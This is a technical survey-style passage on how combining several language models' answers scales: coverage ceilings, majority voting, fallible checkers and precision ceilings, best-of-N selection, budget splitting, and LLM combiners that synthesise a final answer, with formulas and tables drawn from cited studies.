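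Rozza and colleagues tested these rules on a weaker and more uneven pool of nine models with up to three billion parameters, using 1,560 questions. Majority voting scored 63.0%, inverse surprising popularity 69.1%, and the optimal weights, with accuracies taken from labelled questions, 73.0%. The best single model scored 75.0%. Better weights closed most of the gap between majority voting and the best model, but none of these rules matched that model.

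The paper's own method reached 76.9% accuracy, two points above the best single model. It samples each model eight times, keeps the whole spread of answers, and estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without labels. Keeping the spread of answers added 8.4 points to the majority vote, and weighting the models by estimated reliability added another 5.5. Most of the lead over the best single model came from GSM8K, where that model happened to be weak. The models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but extending the method to account for groups of models that favor the same wrong answer slightly reduced accuracy.

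### Finding out which ceiling binds

A designer whose system has stopped improving needs to know whether to look for different agents or for a better way of choosing among their answers. Comparing accuracy with coverage on questions with known answers separates the two. For any rule that returns one of the agents' answers,

$$1-\text{accuracy}=\beta+(\text{coverage}-\text{accuracy}).$$

The first term counts the questions that no agent got right, and the second counts those that at least one agent got right but the rule got wrong. In the pool of nine models that Rozza and colleagues tested, coverage was 94.3%, meaning that at least one model was right on that share of the questions. Majority voting lost 37 points, of which fewer than six came from questions that every model missed and 31 came from the vote. A tenth model could recover at most those six points by answering questions that the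 other nine missed, so the voting rule was the first thing to improve.

Coverage and accuracy are both worth plotting against the number of agents. If coverage has flattened and accuracy is close to it, neither more agents of the same kind nor a better selector will help. If coverage keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the new agents are producing correct answers that the aggregation rule fails to pick. The comparison works whether the aggregator is a vote or a checker, but it can't show whether any practical checker could recognise the correct answers that the current rule misses.

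Coverage also counts lucky guesses. Nine agents picking at random among four options would include a right answer 92.5% of the time, and 67 agents would almost always include one. So a co-failure rate of zero on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of what a large pool knows, and the gap of 31 points, measured mostly on multiple-choice questions, overstates what a better rule could recover. Free-response questions are a stricter test because guesses rarely succeed. On the 54 GPQA questions that still made sense without their options, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* found none that every model got wrong when a panel of five judge models graded the answers. When an answer counted as right only if all five judges accepted it, every model got four of the 54 wrong.

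## Picking one answer with a fallible checker

Voting discards a right answer if too few calls gave it. A *checker* judges each candidate separately, so it can in principle pick out a right answer that only one call in a thousand produced. The checker may be a set of tests run on a program, a judge model that reads the answer, or a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Nearly all checkers make mistakes, and those that accept wrong answers limit accuracy no matter how many calls the system makes.

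### The precision ceiling

The basic procedure is to draw N candidates, let the checker accept or reject each one, and return one of the accepted candidates at random. If the checker rejects them all, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

Let p be the probability that a candidate is right. The checker accepts a right candidate with probability τ, the *true acceptance rate*, and a wrong one with probability f, the *false acceptance rate*. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and is accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1−p).

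Suppose that the candidates for a question are independent. The checker accepts at least one of them with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Each accepted candidate is right with probability a/s, however many others the checker accepted, so the one that the system returns is right with that probability too. Multiplying the two gives

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

As N grows, the second factor tends to 1 and accuracy rises toward a/s. This limit is the *precision ceiling*, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

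Iyengar proves this formula and a longer one for candidates from several models. The proof uses the fact that picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as shuffling the candidates and taking the first accepted one. The formula therefore also covers a system that generates up to N candidates one at a time and stops at the first that passes.

Take p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then a = 0.27, s = 0.41 and the ceiling is 65.9%. The last column of the table shows a stricter checker, which misses half the right answers but accepts only 5% of the wrong ones:

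| Candidates (N) | Coverage | Lenient checker (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2) | Strict checker (τ = 0.5, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.429 | 0.272 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.579 | 0.453 |
| 8 | 0.942 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.658 | 0.780 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.811 |

With eight candidates, at least one is right 94.2% of the time, but the system with the lenient checker returns a right one only 64.9% of the time. If we call the inputs good when at least one candidate is right, the aggregator error ε is 10% with one candidate and 31% with eight, and it approaches 34% as more are added. The error grows because extra candidates give the checker more wrong answers to accept on questions where a right one is already available.

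Some systems return a rejected candidate when the checker accepts none. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the formula for this case. With the lenient checker, this fallback raises accuracy from 27% to 30% for one candidate and by less than 0.1 percentage points for eight. The ceiling stays the same because, with many candidates, the checker almost always accepts at least one.

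### Missed right answers and accepted wrong ones

The ceiling is easier to read as odds. Among accepted candidates, the ratio of right to wrong is

$$\frac{a}{s-a}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau}{f}.$$

When a candidate passes the checker, the odds that it is right are multiplied by τ/f, which is 4.5 for the lenient checker and 10 for the strict one. This ratio does not depend on the number of candidates.

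More calls can make up for right answers the checker rejects, but not for wrong answers it accepts. The strict checker rejects half of the right answers, so it does badly with one or two candidates. With sixteen, there is usually another right answer for it to accept, and it is well ahead. More calls don't fix false acceptances because an accepted wrong answer is as likely to be returned as an accepted right one, and further calls add both in the same proportion.

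*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) says that rejecting correct answers reduces "throughput, not precision". This is exactly true only if f is zero. If the lenient checker's τ fell to 0.45 while its f stayed at 0.2, wrong answers would make up a larger share of what it accepts, and the ceiling would drop from 66% to 49%.

The ceiling also depends on the question. With the lenient checker, it is 95% where p = 0.8 and only 4% where p = 0.01. As N grows, accuracy on a whole benchmark approaches the average of these ceilings. Unlike the accuracy of a vote, it never falls as N grows, because $S_N$ cannot fall on any single question. But on hard questions, when extra calls produce an answer where the system would otherwise have returned nothing, that answer is usually wrong.

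A long search is therefore a reason to doubt the accepted answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, for problems where only one attempt in N passes the checker, the expected share of passes that are false rises with N. In practice p is unknown, and a long run of rejections is evidence that it is low. If p were known, the number of rejections would add no information.

### Why a weak model may never catch a strong one

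The first systematic account of this ceiling for language models is probably *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024). They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests.

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python tasks. Each task has a few tests that run the program on sample inputs, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the standard for whether a solution was correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

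Some solutions passed the original tests but were wrong. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program by the small model CodeGen-6B also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that failed the extended tests. This came largely from tasks with poor tests, and such tasks were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct.

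If a strong model is right 85% of the time in one call, and a weak model's solutions that pass the checker are right 80% of the time, no number of attempts will let the weak model match the strong one, because 80% is its ceiling. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

These ceilings are estimates of what an unlimited budget would achieve. When none of a model's solutions to a task passed, the share of correct passes was unknown, so Stroebl and colleagues gave upper and lower bounds. They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing solution from every model failed the extended tests, because the extended tests for those tasks were probably faulty. If the extended tests miss any bugs, the true ceilings would be even lower.

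### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

A program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues scored a right answer as 1 and no answer as 0, and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared, even with no penalty for computation.

They explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put 58% of the tasks in the easy group, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest in the hard group, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first solution that passes, these values give the following results, as percentages of all tasks:

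| Attempt | Right answers added | Wrong answers added | Share of new answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

Two attempts finish nearly all the easy tasks, and the hard ones that remain yield more wrong answers than right ones. An attempt is worth making only if the number of right answers it adds exceeds the number of wrong ones multiplied by the penalty. The system should therefore make two attempts when the penalty is 1, one when it is 2, and none when it is 10.

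The best number of attempts varied a good deal between models. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those families when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Stronger models and fixed tests

Iyengar used the same released solutions, among other data, to measure f, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the 17 models by f gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The pattern was similar on MBPP and the competition-programming benchmark CodeContests. One likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a short list of tests catches fewer of them.

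Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier study, but the two studies measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues found that *weaker* models have more wrong solutions among those that pass. Both findings can hold at once, because a strong model produces few wrong solutions in the first place. Suppose the weak model is right on 100 of 1,000 attempts. With f = 1.5%, about 14 of its 900 wrong solutions pass, and 88% of the passing solutions are right. If the strong model is right on 900 of 1,000, 31 of its 100 wrong solutions pass with f = 31%, and 97% of its passing solutions are right. (The success rates here are invented.)

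For reward models, the effect depended on the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 8B version on MATH-500. Under a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about as many as chance would give. The reward models had scored both right and wrong answers from the larger model higher. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to reset, so a developer who switches to a stronger model needs to measure f again.

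### Returning the highest-scoring candidate

Many systems skip the threshold and return the candidate with the highest score. As N grows, that candidate's score approaches the top of the score range. Iyengar proves that accuracy tends to the precision at the top, which is the share of right answers among the candidates with the very highest scores. This can be higher or lower than a/s, which averages over everything the checker accepts.

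Suppose again that 30% of candidates are right, and that the scores fall into three bands. The top band holds 1% of candidates, of which 40% are right. The middle band holds 40%, of which 66.5% are right, and the bottom band holds 59%, of which 5% are right. Accepting the upper two bands and picking at random among them gives the same 65.9% ceiling as before. Returning the highest-scoring candidate, with ties broken at random, gives about 64% accuracy with nine candidates but only 54% with 64, and accuracy approaches 40% as the number of candidates grows. In 92% of sets of eight candidates, none falls in the top band, so a small trial would hardly reveal the problem. If 95% of the top band were right instead, the limit would be 95%.

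Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write accuracy as an integral over score ranks. If Q(u) is the probability that a candidate at quantile u of the scores is right, then

$$S_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ shifts towards u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be right than lower-scoring ones.

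Whether accuracy saturates depends on how often the checker makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues consider scores that equal the true quality of an answer plus an independent random error:

- If the errors follow a bell curve, an extreme score almost always belongs to a right answer, and accuracy tends to 100%.
- If large errors are somewhat more common, as in the Laplace distribution, accuracy levels off. With p = 0.3 and a Laplace error of scale 0.5, the limit is 76%.
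- If very large errors are more common still, an extreme score reflects mainly the error, and accuracy falls back to that of a randomly chosen candidate.

The errors may also differ between right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study bell-shaped scores whose mean and spread differ between right and wrong answers. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. Write $\Delta_\mu$ for the gap between the two means and $\Delta_\sigma$ for the gap between the two spreads. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

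$$N^*=e^{\frac12\left(\Delta_\mu/\Delta_\sigma\right)^2}.$$

If the means are one unit apart, the turning point is about 23 candidates when the spreads differ by 0.4 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

Yano and colleagues scored answers from a public collection that has 10,000 answers for each combination of problem and model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, so Yano's team suggests that results may often decline as candidates are added. Gui and colleagues found such declines to be rare. The top-scoring eighth of answers contained a smaller share of right answers than the whole pool in only six of 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, all in programming. One reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points by 32. With three others, results fell with every candidate beyond the first, and the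 total loss at 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points. The two studies need not conflict, because a decline that starts at 3,000 answers cannot appear in pools of 32.

In most cases the curve flattens early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, and the median curve was within about three points of its best value by ten candidates.

A judge model that uses coarse scores can also give several candidates the same top mark, so the system has to pick among them at random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but all four tie, so a random pick has an expected quality of 0.74.

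The better method varies by task and has to be measured for each one. Iyengar found that on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500, returning the answer with the highest combined score from many checkers was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking an answer that a judge model accepted. But on GPQA's science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for accepting or rejecting answers with a single judge call.

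### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

A fixed budget has to pay for both candidates and checks. Iyengar built a planner that estimates p, τ and f from a small set of questions with known answers, then uses the success formula to choose the models, the number of candidates and the amount of checking. The test was how far its choice fell short, on new questions, of the best split in hindsight. These are the average shortfalls in percentage points:

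| Rule | MATH, simulated checker | CodeContests, simulated checker | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Spread the budget evenly over all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |
| Iyengar's planner | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The rule of using the strongest model loses 12 points because small budgets don't cover even one call to it, so the rule submits nothing. With those budgets, the planner instead gets three answers from a smaller model and solves 36% of the problems. When the budget covers the strong model, using it is a good rule, and on CodeContests with real tests the rule's shortfall was not significantly different from the planner's.

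The best amount of checking also depends on the task. When each judge call used as much of the budget as a new candidate, "maximum verification", with nine judge calls per candidate, scored 1.69 points below the best split between candidates and judge calls on MATH-500 and 3.84 points below it on GPQA. A single call per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but scored 2.58 points below the best split on GPQA, where the extra judgements helped. The planner stayed within 0.1 points of the best split on both.

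With only one candidate, a checker cannot raise the success rate. Returning the candidate unchecked succeeds with probability p, while filtering it first succeeds with probability τp. Iyengar shows this with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a judge model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Discarding patches rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the judge discarded about 23% of the correct patches. The planner used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, which is consistent with the earlier example, where the strict checker did better at sixteen candidates.

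When a budget must cover many questions, spending most of it on the hardest often fails, as Bae (2026) shows in *Give Up to Get More*. If the system fixes the number of attempts per question in advance, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, attempt k+1 helps only when it succeeds after the first k fail. It therefore adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of solved questions, which is largest at p = 1/(k+1). A sixteenth attempt raises the chance of solving a question by 2.4 percentage points if p = 1/16, by 0.1 points if p = 0.001, and by almost nothing if p = 0.5. The best allocation therefore spends little on hopeless questions as well as easy ones.

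Acting on this requires knowing which questions are hopeless. On the hardest set of questions, using a related model's past success rates to choose which one to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per question. Without such information, no policy that Bae tested did better than trying each unsolved question in turn.

### Results with newer models

Most of these measurements come from old models. Iyengar's paper dates from October 2026, but it reuses public collections of answers from models such as Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-4o. The measured values of p, τ and f depend on the model, although the formulas do not.

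Two reports from 2026 cover more recent models, though with very few candidates. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every issue in SWE-bench Verified. They solved 76.1% of the issues on average, and 84.4% were solved by at least one model. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then chose among the three patches for each issue, and the patches it chose solved 78.2% of the issues. This closed about a quarter of the gap between random and perfect selection, and beat the best single model by 1.4 points.

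*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super chose among three of its own attempts, its score rose by 1.1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench. On part of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this method closed about 70% of the gap between one attempt and a perfect choice among three. A fact may be easier to confirm than a patch. In both reports, capable models still clearly lose accuracy because of the checker, but three candidates are too few to show where accuracy would level off.

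### Exact checkers

The ceiling lifts when f is zero. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and if it accepts the proof, as Stroebl and colleagues note, the proof is guaranteed to be correct. The success formula then becomes

$$S_N=1-(1-\tau p)^N,$$

which tends to 1 on any question where τp is above zero. With τ = 0.9, a model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts succeeds 98.9% of the time within 5,000 attempts. If the proof assistant sometimes runs out of time on a valid proof, that only adds to the number of attempts, unless it happens with every valid proof that the model can find.

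The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone mistranslates the original question into the formal language, the proof assistant can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim, which is a false acceptance for the user.

An almost exact checker may be good enough for a limited number of attempts. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate on a question by at most Nf(1−p), compared with a checker with the same τ that never accepts a wrong answer. With f = 0.0001 and 100 attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point.

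With a large budget, f has to be small compared with p. If τ = 0.9, the ceiling with a false acceptance rate of 1% is 97% on a question with p = 0.3, but only 8% on one with p = 0.001. Similarly, in Bae's experiments, the gain from choosing questions well remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

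## A language model as the combiner

A *combiner* is a language model that reads all N outputs and writes the final answer itself. Unlike voting or selection, it can return an answer that no agent gave. Perplexity's Model Council uses a combiner, and long reports often require one because they seldom match closely enough for a vote.

Mixture-of-Agents (Wang et al., 2024) made this kind of synthesis popular. Several models answer a request, each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own, and a final model writes the output. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests, a mixture of open-weight models had a win rate of 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li et al., 2025) tested a simpler version, Self-MoA, which samples the strongest model several times and combines its answers. Self-MoA beat the mixture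 by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by an average of 3.8 points on tests of knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics. A combiner apparently gains more from good inputs than from varied ones. These scores do not show how much the final model took from its inputs and how much it could have done alone.

### Keeping, dropping and adding answers

On a question with one right answer, four things can happen:

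- The combiner keeps a right answer that at least one input contained.
- It drops the right answer and repeats a wrong one from another input.
- It adds a new error, meaning a wrong answer that no input contained.
- It reaches a right answer that no input contained.

A vote or a checker can only keep or drop the agents' answers, but a language model can also write a new answer, which may introduce new errors. These errors lower accuracy only when one of the agents' answers was right, because otherwise they replace one wrong answer with another.

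Count the inputs as good when at least one of them is right, so that the probability of good inputs is the coverage, $C_N$. The r, g formula for an imperfect final step still applies, but the chances of a right answer from good inputs and from all-wrong ones, $r_N$ and $g_N$, can now change with N:

$$S_N=r_N\,C_N+g_N\,(1-C_N).$$

Going from N inputs to a larger number N′ changes accuracy by

$$(r_{N'}-g_{N'})(C_{N'}-C_N)+C_N(r_{N'}-r_N)+(1-C_N)(g_{N'}-g_N).$$

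The first term is the gain from extra coverage, which shrinks towards zero because coverage cannot exceed 100%. The second term is the loss if the combiner now keeps the right answer less often on questions that already had one among the inputs. If $r_N$ continues to fall after coverage levels off, accuracy peaks and then declines.

The following table is an illustration with invented numbers. Each call is right 40% of the time, independently of the others, and the combiner reaches a right answer on 10% of all-wrong sets:

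| Inputs (N) | Coverage | $r_N$ | Right answers kept | Right answers no input contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.96 | 0.384 | 0.060 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.94 | 0.602 | 0.036 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.90 | 0.783 | 0.013 | 0.796 |
| 8 | 0.983 | 0.84 | 0.826 | 0.002 | 0.828 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.76 | 0.760 | 0.000 | 0.760 |

When the number of inputs rises from four to eight, the extra coverage adds 8.3 points and the fall in $r_N$ subtracts 5.2. From eight to sixteen, the extra coverage adds only 1.1 points and the fall in $r_N$ subtracts 7.9.

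A combiner does better than a perfect selector, which always finds a right answer if there is one, when the right answers it adds outnumber the ones it drops:

$$g_N(1-C_N)>(1-r_N)\,C_N.$$

In the table, this happens only with a single input. With two inputs, the combiner gives a right answer that neither input had on 3.6% of questions and loses a right answer that at least one input had on 3.8%. With more inputs, there are few questions that every input gets wrong, so the combiner has few chances to add a right answer.

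### The reading limit

One reason for $r_N$ to fall is that the combiner has too much to read. Liu and colleagues analyse this for an arrangement they call a star, in which every agent sends one message straight to a single aggregator. If each message is m tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the aggregator's context window holds W tokens, then

$$N\le\frac{W}{m}.$$

A context window of 128,000 tokens holds at most 32 messages of 4,000 tokens. Once the window is full, more money can buy better agents, but the combiner can't read any more messages of that length.

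Shorter messages make room for more agents but lose information. For yes-or-no answers, Liu and colleagues describe this loss as the probability that the aggregator reads a message as its opposite. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time. If the aggregator reads three messages without error, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If it reads eleven shorter messages and has a 25% chance of misreading each one, each vote it counts is right only 60% of the time, and the majority is right 75.3% of the time.

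When the aggregator averages numbers, shortening the messages adds an error of variance $\sigma^2(m)$ to each one. As before, v and ρ are the variance and correlation of the agents' own errors. If the messages fill the window, so that N = W/m, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\rho v+\frac{m}{W}\bigl[(1-\rho)v+\sigma^2(m)\bigr].$$

Shortening the messages reduces m/W but raises $\sigma^2(m)$, so an intermediate length can be best. For example, suppose W = 8,000, v = 1, ρ = 0.2, and the added variance is 0.8 at 500 tokens and quadruples whenever the length halves. Sixteen messages of 500 tokens then give a variance of 0.300, while 32 messages of 250 tokens and 8 of 1,000 tokens both give 0.325.

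Liu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited context, the best rule that sees every message is at least as good as the best rule that sees only a summary of them, because it could always produce the summary itself and ignore the rest. Layers of aggregators are therefore useful mainly as a way to work around a limited context window. But the result concerns the best possible rule, and a language model may fall well short of it. In the invented table, the combiner does worse with sixteen inputs than with eight, even though the sixteen include the eight. A designer who saw this could show it only eight of the sixteen and return to 82.8%.

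### Accuracy with two, four and eight inputs

The context window is a constraint when combining runs from agents that search the web, because the log of a single run can be very long. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran each of three open-weight models up to eight times per task and had the same model combine the runs. With GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, the average log was about 65,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token window cannot hold two logs of average length.

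They compared three ways around this problem. The combiner read only the final answers, read a summary of each run, or used tools to search the logs by keyword and open relevant passages. On BrowseComp with eight runs, the three methods scored similarly, at 53.3%, 55.3% and 56.0%. On HealthBench-Hard, which scores long medical answers against a list of criteria, their scores differed widely. A single run scored 8.7, while the combiner scored 15.7 from final answers, 7.4 from summaries and 28.0 with the tools. The summaries had evidently lost details needed to meet the criteria. They were also the most expensive method, adding 41% to the cost of the runs, compared with 5.7% for the tools.

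These are the results for GLM-4.7-Flash with the tools on BrowseComp and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions:

| Runs | BrowseComp: coverage | BrowseComp: combiner | HLE: coverage | HLE: combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | – | 25.0% | – |
| 2 | 37.9% | 37.8% | 34.0% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 49.2% | 45.8% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| 8 | 58.7% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 37.4% |

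Accuracy never fell as runs were added, so any peak lies beyond eight runs. But on HLE the combiner turned little of the extra coverage into right answers. From two runs to eight, coverage rose by 17 points, while accuracy rose by only six.

Dividing accuracy by coverage gives an upper limit on $r_N$, because the combiner may answer some questions correctly even when every run is wrong. On HLE, that limit falls from 92% with two runs to 73% with eight. The true fall may be smaller. If the combiner were right on 10% of the questions where every run is wrong, $r_N$ would have fallen from about 73% to 64%. Part of the decline may also come from the questions, since those that only a larger pool covers tend to be harder and to have one right run among many wrong ones.

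Lee and colleagues examined 19 HLE questions that the combiner got wrong even though at least one run by the model MiniMax-M2.5 was right. In 13 of them, the combiner had opened the decisive passage but misread or ignored it. It had failed to find the passage in only two, so reading more would probably not have prevented most of the errors.

### Right answers in the minority

A combiner is most useful when the right answer is present but outnumbered, since a vote is then bound to fail. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured how often a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, keeps such an answer. The test used 60 problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and 472 sets of four candidate solutions, sorted by how many were right. It compared the combiner with a majority vote and with a *fresh solve*, in which the same model gets the problem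 without the candidates:

| Right candidates | Combiner | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One of four | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When only one candidate answer was right, the combiner lost it about a third of the time, and the vote lost it five times out of six. When two or more were right, the vote scored higher, although that difference may be due to chance. The vote also needed no further model call.

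Discussion among agents seems to protect minority answers less well. Ji and colleagues looked at medical questions on which the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right. A committee whose members reviewed each other's answers settled on the popular wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 60% when the agents pooled their arguments anonymously. Overall, the committee was 1.1 points more accurate than a plain vote but used more than twice as many tokens. In a separate test, making groups of five agents discuss for six rounds brought no consistent gain.

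This fits an earlier result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) separated multi-agent debate into the exchange of arguments and the vote that follows. Across seven benchmarks, the vote alone accounted for most of the gain that people usually credit to debate. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent's expected chance of being right stays the same from one round to the next, so arguing changes individual answers without improving them on average.

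Training can make a combiner better at keeping minority answers. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to combine solutions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The untrained model got 35% of AIME 2025 problems right with a single solution, and the trained combiner got 50% right. Its lead over majority voting was largest on problems where few solutions agreed on the most common answer.

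### Right answers from wrong inputs

When all four candidates were wrong, Farmanfarmaian's combiner still solved 15.5% of the problems. The same model solved 27.7% of these problems without seeing the candidates, so reading them did more harm than good, even if some contained useful steps.

The combiner often repeated answers it had read. When every candidate was wrong, 84.5% of the combiner's wrong answers on AIME and 89.2% on HMMT matched one of the candidates. Some of this overlap would have happened anyway, since 37% and 51% of the wrong fresh solves also matched a candidate. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points compared with a fresh solve, and more than half of the wrong answers in that test matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The combiner wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh solve, so it may have settled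 on an answer too early.

The model can combine partial results when the task is simple enough. In a constructed test, the answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong candidate. The combiner's answers were correct 76.7% of the time, while fresh attempts at the problem never were. Real competition problems can seldom be divided into such clearly separate parts.

If the estimates are right, the combiner beats a fresh solve overall unless every candidate is wrong in roughly two thirds or more of the sets. The harm on those all-wrong sets is uncertain because only about 20 problems showed any difference there, and because the candidates stopped at their first answer, which removed any later corrections. Larger models may behave differently.

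*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model cannot build right solutions from wrong ones. In its experiments, a model reads several of its own solutions, writes a new set, and repeats. For two 4B models, one of which Farmanfarmaian also used, accuracy never exceeded the initial coverage of four solutions. This result does not establish the claim, because accuracy also stays below coverage when a combiner solves some questions from wrong solutions but loses right answers on more. Farmanfarmaian's 15.5% shows that the model common to both studies sometimes succeeds from wrong inputs, even if it would have done better without them.

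The same paper contains a possible exception. An untrained base model got worse with every round, dropping from 15.5% to 11.5% after three, but a version trained to combine solutions rose from 19.7% to 31.5%. That final figure is higher than the trained model's initial coverage of four solutions, which was 27.4%. But the experiment generated 32 solutions per problem, and repeated rounds can carry forward a right answer from any of them, so the result is not clear evidence of synthesis.

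Beating a majority vote is even weaker evidence that a combiner does more than select an answer, because a good checker can also beat a vote without producing a new one. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that its combiner outperformed majority voting on eight of nine datasets and argues that the combiner uses the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. In some of the paper's examples, the combiner made an extra tool call to verify a claim, which gave it evidence that the agents had not collected.

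The best evidence for synthesis comes from long research tasks. On HealthBench-Hard, the combiner that Lee and colleagues tested scored 24.5 from two runs, while the better of the two scored 21.3 on average. A combiner can use the good parts of both runs, which picking one run cannot do. Some of the gain may come from rewriting alone, and giving the combiner a single run would test this. With eight runs, the combiner scored 28.0, well below the best run's 40.9.

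Lee and colleagues also had the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 combine eight runs by GLM-4.7-Flash. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, at least one of the eight runs was right on 72% of the questions, and MiniMax answered more than 72% correctly. MiniMax scores 64% when it does the research itself in a single run. As the combiner, it could search only the runs' logs, not the documents, so the extra correct answers came either from evidence that GLM had found and misused or from MiniMax's own memory.

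### Central coordination

In many agent systems, the combining model also divides the task, assigns the parts and checks the results as they come in. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared this central arrangement with a single agent, with agents that work separately, and with agents that talk to each other directly. Central coordination raised performance by about 81% on financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

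The study also estimated that, relative to a single agent, separate agents with no one checking their work multiplied errors by 17.2, while agents under a coordinator multiplied them by 4.4. A central model can evidently stop many errors before they reach the output. However, r and g cannot be calculated from these figures, because the coordinator also decided what the agents worked on.

### Added knowledge or a single point of failure

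One argument for synthesis is that the co-failure bound does not hold for a combiner, which can succeed on questions that every agent misses. This is most likely to help on long tasks, where one agent may find half the evidence and another agent the other half. Better models should also be better at combining answers, so poor results from a 4B model may not predict how well the strongest current models can do.

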